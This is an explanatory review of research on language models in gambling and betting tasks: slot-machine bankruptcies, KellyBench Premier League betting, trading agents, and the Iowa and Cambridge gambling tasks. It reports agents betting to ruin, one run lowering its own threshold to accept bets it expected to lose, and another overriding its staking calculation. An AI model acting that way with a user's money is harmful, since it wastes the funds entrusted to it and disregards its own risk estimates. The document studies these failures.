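| Who sets the stake | Bankruptcy rate | Games with at least one bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Rounds per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program, at $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA, once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
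| LLaMA, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| LLaMA, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

The bankruptcy rate barely changed when LLaMA could choose its stake once, or when the maximum rose to $100. It jumped from 5% to 85% when LLaMA could choose a new stake each round. With that choice, LLaMA always bet again after its first loss and kept going for about 16 rounds. Its average stake, about $31, was the smallest in the table, but its stakes totalled nearly five times its starting money. Low participation in the first condition cannot explain this result, because the bankruptcy rate there is about 3% even among the 61 games in which LLaMA bet.

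The test doesn't show why choosing a new stake each round matters so much. One likely reason is that it lets a player continue without risking everything. When the stake was fixed at $70, the program bet whatever was left once the balance fell below that amount, so a player who had lost the first bet could either stop with $30 or risk all of it. A player who can choose the stake can bet $5 instead, which looks prudent. But small bets on a losing machine still lead to bankruptcy if the player never stops.

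### Stating the odds and giving advice

Not knowing that the machine was a bad bet doesn't seem to explain the bankruptcies. The payout and win-rate modules together gave the models enough information to work out that it was. Yet in all four models that Lee and colleagues checked under variable betting, prompts with both modules had higher bankruptcy rates than the others. Claude's rate was 32.2% with both modules and 16.6% with the other prompts.

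However, these prompts also contain more modules on average, and prompts with more modules had higher bankruptcy rates. The rate was 11.5% with no modules, 16.3% with one and 59.0% with all five. Among prompts with the same number of modules, the result reversed, and those that stated both odds had bankruptcy rates about 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

The reversal is also flawed because, when the number of modules is fixed, a prompt that includes both the payout and the win rate has less room for the goal and reward modules, which raise bankruptcy most. Among four-module prompts, all of those missing the payout or the win rate contain both the goal and reward modules, compared with only a third of those that state both odds. The lower bankruptcy rates may therefore come from leaving out the goal or reward module. A better test compares the same prompts with and without one module. Using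 this comparison, the 2025 version reported that stating the win rate slightly reduced bankruptcy. Models still went bankrupt when the prompt included both odds statements, with LLaMA doing so in 79% of games.

The researchers also put a sample game in the prompt, showing either a cautious player or one who kept raising the stakes. The example made a clear difference only for Gemini under variable betting, which went bankrupt in 21% of games after seeing the cautious player and 52% after seeing the escalating one. An error in the examples may have contributed to this difference. Both examples overstated the balance after a win by one stake, which made escalation look more profitable because the escalating player won with a larger stake. LLaMA went bankrupt in about 82% of games whichever player it had seen.

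It worked better to tell the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best. In a test with five models and a $70 maximum, adding this instruction cut the average gap in bankruptcy rates between variable and fixed betting from 22.0 to 8.2 percentage points. The two GPT models did not contribute to this drop, because they never went bankrupt in this test with or without the instruction. Under variable betting, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA. Ignorance of the odds cannot explain LLaMA's remaining bankruptcies, because it had been told that the game had a negative expected value.

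### A self-set goal in an investment game

In a second game, each round offered three risky investments and a safe option that returned the money and ended the game. For LLaMA and Gemma, the risky investments paid 1.8 times the stake with a probability of 50%, 3.6 times with 25%, or 9 times with 10%. All three lose 10% on average, so an agent that prefers the 10% chance accepts more variance without improving its expected return. Lee and colleagues describe equal expected losses only for those two models, so the other models' choices are harder to interpret as a preference for risk.

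Each model played 800 games with the goal module and 800 without it, split between fixed and variable betting and across four maximum stakes from $10 to $70.

| Model | Bankruptcy rate without a goal | Bankruptcy rate with a goal | Games with a goal in which the model raised its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 54.1% |
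| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 67.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | 35.2% |

Setting their own goal roughly doubled the six models' average bankruptcy rate, from 19% to 36%. In about half of the games with a goal, the model raised its target during play, though this count includes phrases such as "reach $150" that may not refer to a goal. When the researchers counted only amounts that the commercial models explicitly called a goal, target or aim, the share of games with a raised target was about a third with the goal module and practically zero without it.

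Some of the extra bankruptcies follow from taking a goal seriously. On average, a player in a losing game cannot end with more than the $100 they started with. If the player continues until the balance either reaches a target T or falls to zero, and succeeds with probability p, then p × T can be at most 100. The chance of ruin is therefore at least

1 − 100/T

which is 17% for a target of $120, 50% for $200 and 67% for $300. A model that sets itself the goal of doubling its money and sticks to it will go bankrupt at least half the time, however cleverly it bets. Its mistakes are to choose an ambitious target when a modest one would satisfy the instruction, and to raise the target when it could stop.

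The goal barely changed Gemma's bankruptcy rate, which rose by 0.3 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3 points. Gemma still raised its target in 35% of the games with a goal, so raising the target isn't enough by itself to bankrupt a model. Bankruptcy also doesn't require choosing the riskiest option often, since Claude chose it less than 5% of the time and its bankruptcy rate still doubled.

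Many of the GPT models' answers broke off before they reached a decision, so the program used the last option mentioned. This makes the GPT models' figures less reliable, especially for how often they chose the riskiest investment. Claude and Gemini, which gave complete answers, had a combined bankruptcy rate of 34% with the plain prompt and 53% with the goal module, so the increase doesn't depend on the truncated answers.

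Variable betting mattered much less in this game than at the slot machine. It tended to prolong play without sharply raising the bankruptcy rate. The maximum stake had the strongest effect. Under fixed betting, the bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8% with $10 stakes to 46.5% with $70 stakes. The slot-machine finding about variable betting therefore does not fully generalize, even to another simple gambling game.

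### What the models wrote about their bets

The models usually explained their decisions, and some explanations sounded like a gambler's. Claude took four losses in a row as a sign of "a potential cold streak" and elsewhere concluded from four bets that smaller stakes might do better. After a loss, GPT-4o-mini set itself a target of $100, the amount it had started with.

Lee and colleagues searched the slot-machine answers for expressions typical of such reasoning. Words about recovering losses appeared in more games under variable betting in five of the six models. Longer games offer more chances for any word to appear, but when the researchers counted individual decisions made after a loss, there was still an increase of 5 to 18 percentage points. Outside the prompts that hinted at a pattern, talk of patterns increased under variable betting in four models and decreased in Gemini and LLaMA.

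The goal module complicated this method because a model that has to set a target will naturally write about targets. The researchers therefore wrote a second list of 30 expressions, based on questionnaires about gambling beliefs and with no category for goals, and removed four that the module might prompt. Gambling-like language was still more common with a goal in every model, with increases ranging from 3 points in LLaMA to 42 in GPT-4.1-mini.

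Nobody checked these keyword counts against human judgement, and a search for "recover" can count a warning as a symptom. For example, the researchers list under loss recovery an answer in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it "might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster", but the same sentence goes on to warn that raising bets quickly can use up the money.

Even an accurate count would not show that the stated reasons caused the bets. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 label its emotional state and strategy in every round of a slot-machine game. In 302 rounds on one losing machine, the model called itself both cautious and risk-seeking. Dubedy concludes that the model probably chose its strategy first and added a plausible emotion afterwards.

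### Prompts that invite play

The slot-machine results depend heavily on the prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt at any maximum stake, under fixed or variable betting. With all five prompt modules and a $70 maximum stake, they went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of variable-betting games, respectively. A prompt that places the model in a casino and tells it to set a target and look for a pattern reads like an invitation to play, and it doesn't suggest that the money has any use outside the game. Anyone who controls the prompt could increase a model's losses without changing the machine.

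Dubedy tested such framing by having GPT-4.1 play as a rich person with $10,000 and instructions to avoid unnecessary risk, a middle-income person with $500, or a poor person with $50 and instructions to take calculated risks. The model could play up to 50 rounds and stop at any time. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average and the poor one 37.4, and more than half of the poor character's sessions lasted all 50 rounds. Dubedy compares this to the human tendency to take more risks when facing losses. But the instructions explain most of this difference more simply, and only one of the three machines lost money on average. The model's estimate of the risk hardly changed as it saw more results, so the role seems to have influenced it more than the evidence did.

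LLaMA's results also differ greatly between the two versions of Lee and colleagues' study. In the 2025 version, it went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 slot-machine games, or 3.3%. In the revision, the rate is about 36% across both betting conditions. The prompt printed in the 2025 version states the odds and asks for rational decisions, while the revision's plain prompt does neither. However, the bankruptcy rates of the four commercial models are identical in both versions, which is evidence against the prompts explaining LLaMA's change. Within the revision, LLaMA's gap between fixed and variable betting persisted across four kinds of prompt and four settings of the randomness in its answers.

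### Resemblance to human gamblers

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. They consider the slot-machine study closer to animal research than the other language-model studies of emotion and mental disorder, but they object that half of its prompts hint at a hidden pattern and the researchers then look for belief in such a pattern in the answers. Lee and colleagues left those prompts out of their later search for pattern language, which partly answers the objection. The hint also cannot explain the gap between fixed and variable betting, because both conditions used the same 32 combinations of modules.

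Schulz and Scheuber's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that language models have read many descriptions of gamblers, so a model might simply continue a casino story the way such stories usually go. They suggest asking other models that weren't in the experiment to predict its result from the prompt alone. If those models predict it correctly, the experiment can't distinguish a gambling-like process from an extrapolation of familiar text. None of the 43 studies had run this check.

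The distinction matters less to anyone who lets a model handle money, because the losses are the same, but it matters a great deal to whether "addiction" is the right word. Schulz and Scheuber separate changes that survive into a new conversation from those that disappear with the text that caused them. The slot-machine games can only produce the second kind. Every game starts with $100 and the same model, so the model can't develop a habit from one game to the next or become more careful after going broke.

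Models also respond to losses differently from people in at least one respect. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, which they might still recover, and less after a realised loss, which is final. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) collected more than 50,000 answers from several language models that had to name their next wager after reading about a gain or loss. Large paper losses raised the wagers, as in people, but small ones lowered them. Larger realised losses also led to higher wagers than small ones, the opposite of the human pattern, so an account of loss chasing taken from human psychology would have predicted the wrong bets.

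### Small and older models

All six models are small or fast versions released in 2024 or 2025, and far more capable models have been released since. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from repeating the slot-machine experiment on current models, whose bankruptcy rates could be higher or lower. A stronger model might calculate the expected value and stop, as the two GPT models did under plainer prompts. It might also be better at pursuing the goal set by the prompt, even if that goal requires it to keep betting.

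The closest evidence on the trend is not clearly reassuring. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models with people in a different gambling task. Newer models took more risks, and their loss aversion fell below neutral, meaning that losses affected their choices less than equal gains. However, taking more risks is not necessarily a mistake. A player who values losses and gains equally would still refuse Lee and colleagues' slot machine.

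### A proposed treatment for loss chasing

Du (2025), in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, proposes training models to avoid such behaviour, but the experiments did not involve betting money. Du uses "loss chasing" to mean giving riskier answers after a mistake, such as following a wrong historical claim with a more speculative one. Du compared models trained by this method with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA 2.

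The method penalises wrong answers more heavily than usual during training and teaches the model to estimate probabilities more accurately. It also lowers the model's tolerance for risk after recent errors:

tolerance = normal tolerance × (1 − β × recent errors / all recorded errors)

The model then writes several answers, discards those whose estimated risk is above the tolerance, and gives the best of the rest. At a slot machine, the equivalent would be a limit on stakes that tightens after losses. But the formula can, oddly, reduce the tolerance more for a model with a better record. If β is 0.5, a model that has just made its first mistake has a ratio of 1, so its tolerance falls by half. A model with five recent errors and ten older ones has a ratio of one third, so its tolerance falls by only 17%.

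The reported gains are also hard to trust. The reduction in loss chasing is 24.3% in the abstract but 52.4% in the results section. The second figure matches the drop from GPT-4's rate of 0.187 to the largest trained model's 0.089, but that compares two different models. Compared with the untrained LLaMA 2 of the same size, whose rate was 0.243, the reduction would be 63%. The abstract's 24.3% may be that starting rate written as a percentage. Du names no datasets and gives no sample sizes for these tests, so readers can't judge how much of the difference is due to chance. For betting itself, the remedies with direct evidence are the simpler ones from the slot-machine experiments: not letting the model choose its stake and telling it plainly that stopping is best.

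## Language-model agents betting on a football season

Every bet on a slot machine is a mistake, but the record of bets seldom shows whether the model misjudged the odds or judged them correctly and bet anyway. Football betting makes these two mistakes easier to tell apart. Some football bets may be worth making, so the agent has to estimate its chances, and investigators can compare each stake with the agent's estimate.

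*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The researchers work for General Reasoning, a London start-up that builds such test environments. Each agent started with £220 and was told to make it grow as fast as possible over the long run. The agent went through 120 matchdays in order. On each one, it saw the day's matches and real bookmakers' odds, and could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The program then settled the bets by the real results and gave the agent the new match statistics. Agents could write and run their own prediction code, using results back to 1993, and typically made 500 to 1,000 tool calls in a season.

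Odds of 8.0 return £8 for every £1 staked, so the bet breaks even if it wins one time in eight, or 12.5%. The break-even chances for all the outcomes of a match add up to more than 100%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, here about 5.3%, and a bettor who knows no more than the market can expect to lose roughly 5p per pound staked.

The rules required agents to place at least one bet per matchday, but a bet could be as small as a penny. Losing a penny on all 120 matchdays would cost £1.20, about half a percent of the starting money, so an agent that found no good bets could still finish the season with almost all of its money.

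### The Kelly stake

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds per pound staked (the odds minus one). A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their money multiplies it by 1 + rf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Because these factors multiply over a season, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

g(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where the slope of this curve is zero, which is where pr / (1 + rf) = (1 − p) / (1 − f). Solving for f gives

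f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

This is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. The numerator is the expected profit per pound staked, known as the edge. For the slot machine that pays three times the stake on 30% of plays, r is 2 and the formula gives (0.6 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.05. A player can't stake a negative amount, so the best stake is zero, as it is in any game with a negative expected value.

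Suppose a match is equally likely to have more or fewer than 2.5 goals, and the bookmaker offers odds of 1.90 on each outcome. A bettor who thinks "more" has a 58% chance calculates an edge of 0.9 × 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.102, and the formula gives a stake of 0.102 / 0.9, or 11.3% of the bankroll. The table shows how much of a £220 bankroll is left after 100 such bets if the bettor wins exactly as often as the true chance implies.

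| Stake | True chance 58% (the edge is real) | True chance 50% (the edge is an error) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly, 11.3% | £393 | £69 |
| Quarter Kelly, 2.8% | £283 | £184 |

The bettor in the right-hand column follows the Kelly formula exactly and still loses more than two thirds of the money. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, a 2026 study of forecasting models, warns that this can happen because the formula treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a true edge. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes only a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are estimates.

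Choosing which matches to bet on makes the error worse. A bettor looks for the largest gaps between their forecasts and the odds, and many of those gaps come from the bettor's worst forecasting mistakes. This is similar to maximisation bias in Q-learning.

The formula can also distinguish incompetence from compulsion, where both words describe behaviour. An incompetent bettor has the wrong p and stakes according to it. A compulsive bettor stakes money when their own p shows no edge, or raises f after a loss although p and r have not changed. Both can go bankrupt, but better forecasts would help only the incompetent bettor.

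Claude Opus 4.6's opening day is a clear case of the first kind. The agent had built a model that gave Burnley, a newly promoted club, a 40.1% chance of beating the reigning champions, Manchester City. The odds of 8.0 implied a chance of at most 12.5%. At 40.1%, the full Kelly stake is 31.5% of the bankroll. The agent bet a quarter of that, about £17. It also bet a total of £11 on two other outcomes of the match, and lost all £28.

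### Five models, twenty-five seasons

Grady and colleagues ran each of five models through the season five times. The last column compares the models' forecasts with the bookmakers' using log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to the result that occurred. A lower log loss is better.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs | Log loss above the market's |
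|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. The models ranked in the same order by return as by forecast quality. Even with no bookmaker's margin, a Kelly bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than the odds are. All five models' probabilities were further from the truth than the odds on the bets they placed.

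The gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. All 25 runs used the same season, so one surprising result could help or hurt many of them at once. In simulations that resampled Opus 4.6's daily returns, about a third of the seasons ended in profit.

A person with two years' experience of football modelling, given a week to prepare, made 5.1% from only 39 bets. By their own probabilities, the same bets would lose money 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence that anyone can beat the odds. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model based on a 1997 paper lost 15.4%, and three of the five language models lost more. An agent could limit its losses in a difficult market by staking very little all season, so the agents that lost 50% or 90% must also have believed in advantages they did not have, or failed to control their stakes.

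### Weak forecasts and unused code

Much of the false confidence came from poor testing. One Opus run tested its model partly on the data it had trained on and found a profit of 9,858% on past matches. The three newly promoted clubs were another common problem, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general way of handling them. Luton, for example, had last played in the top division in 1992, before the match records began. A Kimi run used Sheffield United's win rate over three decades to calculate an edge of 233% on the club, which was bottom of the league.

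Several Opus runs recognised that their forecasts for promoted clubs were implausible but bet on them anyway because they had committed to a model-based strategy. The instructions may have encouraged this. Match results from 2023–24 are probably in the models' training data, so the researchers told agents to follow rules and threatened to ban them for betting on intuition. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the Burnley match in its reasoning and then set it aside. Agents that take these instructions seriously may also dismiss justified doubts about their forecasts.

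The agents often set stakes badly too. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion, but nine runs had no principled way to set stakes, and seven wrote Kelly code that they never called. One Gemini run with unused Kelly code bet a flat £10 each time until it ran out of money. Its bet-to-balance ratio rose after every loss even though it never decided to escalate, as with fixed betting at the slot machine.

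The most reckless-looking bet in the season's betting record was an accident. A Kimi run had written a correct function for fractional Kelly stakes but could not format its tool calls properly, and sent about fifty broken commands in a row. One malformed call put £251, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. The bankroll must have been about £256 at the time, so the agent was ahead of its starting £220 when the formatting error ruined it.

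Runs that kept updating their forecasts and strategy lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive runs lost 49.6%, and fully static runs lost 70.0%. Adapting may not have caused the smaller losses, because the stronger models adapted more and may have bet better for other reasons. The most profitable Opus run kept the same approach all season, staking a quarter of the Kelly amount with a cap of 8% of the bankroll.

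A small follow-up experiment is better evidence for incompetence. With help from betting professionals, the researchers had written a 52-point marking scheme for sound strategy, which covered topics such as fractional Kelly stakes and promoted teams. Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.7% over three runs when it could read this scheme, compared with 11.2% without it. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the improvement is what one would expect if the agent's main problem was not knowing how to bet. In the slot-machine experiment, by contrast, LLaMA-3.1-8B often went bankrupt even though its prompt recommended stopping at once.

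### What the agents did after losing

Grady and colleagues do not calculate how stakes changed after losses, so the evidence on loss chasing comes from their written accounts of individual runs. Several describe the opposite of loss chasing. One Opus run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount after a series of losses. The Opus run that lost £28 on the first day concluded that its model relied too heavily on home advantage, rebuilt it around the bookmakers' odds, and recovered from £135 to £219. A GPT-5.4 run found that it could not forecast better than the market and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays.

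The best GPT-5.4 run staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet, or about £40 when the bankroll peaked at £496. After a long losing streak it bet £8.64, which implies that its bankroll had fallen to £108. That bet won at odds of 10.0 and rescued the season. The agent was lucky, but its stakes had also shrunk with its bankroll because it bet a fixed percentage.

Three other runs come closer to gambling-like behaviour. In a GLM-5 run, the bankroll rose to £464 on winning longshots, then fell to £155 over the last fifteen matchdays while the agent was, in the researchers' words, "chasing underdogs". The phrase describes which teams the agent backed, not whether it raised its stakes. The agent also retrained its model every matchday, so it may simply have kept following forecasts that favoured outsiders.

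A Gemini run that went bankrupt lowered its minimum expected profit to −10%, so it accepted bets that would lose money on average by its own estimates. Errors in those estimates can't excuse this, and neither can the daily betting rule, which a one-penny bet would have satisfied. The behavior fits the definition of compulsive betting given above, although it is unclear from the account whether losses prompted the change.

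The strongest candidate for loss chasing is a run in which Kimi overrode its own Kelly calculation, staked everything on its last bet and ended bankrupt. A player trying to win back losses might do the same, but the account doesn't include the balance before the bet or the agent's reason for it. Even if it was loss chasing, it was one run in 25.

The bankruptcy rates in this experiment and the slot-machine one can't be compared directly, because the football agents were newer models with code, data and an explicit aim of long-term growth, and their prompt described a forecasting job. Other seasons might have produced different losing streaks and different reactions to them. General Reasoning has a commercial interest in environments that current models fail, though this affects the choice of task more than the settled bets. News coverage such as Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting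 on soccer* (2026) drew on an earlier version with eight models and three runs each. That version singled out Grok 4.20, but two of Grok's three runs stopped before the season ended, and the current version omits the model.

### Newer models and other stakes

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave newer language models a related task. Each agent started with a virtual $10, built models to predict market returns from disguised data, and staked money on them in four rounds. The payout was the stake multiplied by a score between −1 and +1. With the same prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 agents gained 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. The platform's benchmark model gained 28.2%.

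When Opus agents could choose their stakes, 11 of 16 staked their whole balance on their models in every round. This was probably right, because the Kelly principle favours staking everything when losses are small and rare enough. A score of −0.05 costs only 5% of the stake, and apart from 25 stakes on forecasts that agents had deliberately inverted, only 16 of 714 stakes lost anything. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked. In the experiment that gave agents full freedom, those that never staked had ended their turn while still building models and were never restarted, so caution doesn't explain why they didn't stake.

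The researchers also split the 18.1-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into its causes. Staking decisions accounted for 0.6 points, missed rounds for 4.8, and forecast quality for nearly all the rest. The study did not measure whether agents raised their stakes after a losing round.

Agents can also size their bets badly when their forecasts are reasonable. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four agents through the tournament's 104 matches. Three staked more when they were more confident, with correlations between confidence and stake from 0.53 to 0.85. Claude's correlation was −0.20, because it staked most on unlikely outcomes that it thought the market had underpriced. It bet against the market 58% of the time and was the only agent to lose money overall.

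Under the Kelly formula, Claude's preference for large stakes on longshots is a staking error even if the edge is real. For a bet with a 30% chance of winning at odds of 4.0, the edge is 0.20 and the formula gives a stake of 6.7% of the bankroll. For a 70% chance at odds of 1.6, the edge is smaller, 0.12, but the stake is 20% because the bettor will lose less often. Such large stakes on longshots increase variance without a matching increase in growth. The published correlations don't connect Claude's preference for them to earlier losses.

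### Trading agents after a loss

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) tested directly for loss chasing. They examined four agents' 2,627 trades, most of which were simulated at live prices. Each trade had a stop, a price at which the program would close the position to limit the loss. An agent trying to win its money back might set wider stops. The median stop was no wider after one or two consecutive losses than after a win, and one agent's was narrower after losses.

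The result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the researchers' company, Hygentra AI, built the agents and set their risk rules through its prompts. The test also ignored position size, so an agent could have doubled its stake after a loss without affecting the result.

A second test checked whether the agents traded more often after losing. It compared the share of trades that followed a loss with the overall share of losing trades, and the two agreed to within 0.3 percentage points. But if an agent makes one trade at a time, every loss has exactly one next trade, so the two shares nearly match however soon the agent trades again. These agents could hold several positions at once, so their shares could differ more, but a convincing test would measure the time between a loss and the next trade.

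A larger dataset supports the same conclusion and has fewer of these problems. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,400 closed positions from a fleet of user-created agents trading mostly simulated money. The agents traded with leverage, which multiplies both gains and losses. The amount of leverage depended mainly on a risk slider set by the user, and recent profits and losses had far less effect. This is evidence against strong loss chasing across the fleet, though individual agents could still have done it.

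The fleet still lost about $217,000 in seven weeks. Median leverage was five times the money put up for both calm and volatile assets, and positions tended to be somewhat larger in the more volatile ones. The exchange forcibly closed 0.7% of positions after heavy losses in the calmest sixth of trades and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. Forced closures were more common among agents that stated before a trade how far the price could move before one occurred (5.8%) than among those that did not (1.2%). Barton and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to make this calculation when it already intends an aggressive trade.

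Losses can distort trading even when traders don't raise their stakes. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders were more likely to sell assets that had risen since they bought them than ones that had fallen, even after the study accounted for their price expectations. Investors call this the disposition effect. Like chasing losses, holding a losing asset keeps open the chance of breaking even, but it puts no new money at risk. The Hygentra agents, by contrast, held losing positions for less time than winning ones, as expected given their automatic stops.

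The displays that agents read can influence their trading more than their recent results do. The fleet's agents saw a short list of assets with large price moves or trading volumes, including the top three gainers. They chose the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although market conditions for the two were nearly identical. Anyone who controlled the list could therefore have steered the agents' money towards a chosen asset, if they could also make its price jump enough for it to appear there.

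## Language models on psychologists' gambling tasks

A model's best choice at the slot machine was to quit. Psychologists' gambling tasks, by contrast, offer at least some good choices. Language models have often matched or beaten people on two of these tasks.

### How the four tasks work

The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether a player learns to avoid choices that pay well immediately but cost more later. Antoine Bechara and others introduced it in 1994 to study poor decisions after damage to part of the frontal lobe. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player how large or how frequent the penalties are.

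In the original card order, deck B has a $1,250 penalty on the ninth card and deck D has a $250 penalty on the tenth. The table shows a player's running total from each deck.

| Cards drawn | Deck B | Deck D |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +$800 | +$400 |
| 9 | −$350 | +$450 |
| 10 | −$250 | +$250 |

Deck B looks twice as good as deck D for the first eight cards, but it loses an average of $25 per card while D gains $25. Deck A has the same average as B, and C the same as D, but their penalties are spread over five cards in every ten. The usual score is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B.

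The Cambridge Gambling Task shows players the odds, so they don't have to learn them by playing. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and guesses the colour of the one that hides a token. They then bet 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95% of their points, and a correct guess wins the amount bet. With seven red boxes and three blue ones, red wins 70% of the time. The task measures how often players pick the more common colour and whether they bet more when the odds are better, which psychologists call risk adjustment.

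In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump adds to a prize that the player can bank at any time but loses if the balloon bursts. The task measures how much risk a player will take when the risk is unknown and growing. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses three kinds of balloon, which burst on the first pump with a probability of 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128. If a balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump up to the Nth, a player who plans k pumps banks an average of k × (1 − k/N). This average is highest when k is half of N, which is four pumps for the riskiest balloon and 64 for the safest.

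The Columbia Card Task is similar, but the player knows the odds. The player turns over cards from a set of 32, knowing how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, and a loss card subtracts a larger amount and ends the round. If one loss card subtracts 250 points and each gain card adds 30, the best plan is to turn over 23 cards. With three such loss cards and gain cards worth only 10, the best plan is to turn over none. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave four language models text versions of the balloon and card tasks. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each possible answer, which removes the randomness of a single reply.

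### Five models and 120 people on the Iowa task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, tested five models and 360 people recruited at two Chinese universities. Each person did one of three tasks, and 120 played the Iowa task. This version lasted 80 rounds, replaced the decks with treasure chests and used different payoffs. All five models scored significantly higher than the people.

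| Player | Advantage over people (Cohen's d) | Deck C, last ten rounds | Deck D, last ten rounds | Losing decks, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 32.3% | 29.4% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 26.8% | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.97 | 39.9% | 56.6% | 3.5% |
| o4-mini | 2.44 | 80.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.46 | 9.3% | 87.9% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.50 | 57.9% | 39.3% | 2.8% |

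Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores follow bell curves, an average run by the model beats about 87% of people at a d of 1.14 and about 99% at a d of 2.5.

To find out how the players learned, Li and colleagues fitted a model in which each deck has a value. In every round all four values shrink to a fraction A of what they were, and the chosen deck's value then changes by the subjective size u of the result:

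u = x^α for a gain of x, and u = −λx^α for a loss of x

A low α makes large amounts feel only slightly bigger than small ones, and λ measures how much more losses count than gains.

The average A was 0.71 for people and between 0.86 and 0.99 for the language models. By the formula, a result keeps 3% of its influence after ten rounds in people and 80% in DeepSeek-R1. But the models received a full list of their earlier choices and results before every decision, while the people had to remember theirs. The difference in A may be due more to that list than to a difference in how they learn.

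The larger difference is in α, which averaged 0.32 for people and 0.82 to 0.95 for the models. On the standard decks, with people's average parameters, ten cards from deck B have a total subjective value of +29 and ten from deck D have +25, so the losing deck, B, looks slightly better. With Claude's parameters, the totals are −189 and +184. In this account, people go wrong because one huge penalty hardly feels worse than a moderate one, and the models avoid the mistake because they weigh amounts almost in proportion to their size.

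The models also differed from one another. Decks C and D pay the same on average, and people used them about equally, but Claude strongly preferred D, which has rare, larger penalties, and o4-mini strongly preferred C, which has frequent, smaller ones. GPT-4o still preferred D across 19 variations in the prompt and settings, including an instruction to play as a risk-taker.

Keeping a good record of past draws helps a player avoid a losing deck only after its penalties have appeared. To keep a model drawing from such a deck, someone could give each card a 1% chance of a $12,500 penalty. The deck would still lose $25 per card on average, but a player who drew from it 80 times would have a 45% chance of seeing no penalty.

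### High scores from reckless bets

On the Cambridge task, the models nearly always picked the more common colour, while people often picked the less common one when the boxes were split six to four. The models' bets varied much more than their colour choices.

| Model | Advantage over people (Cohen's d) | Usual bet |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.16 | about 90% of points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.04 | about 90% |
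| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | over 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 (not significant) | mostly under 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.48 | mostly under 30% |

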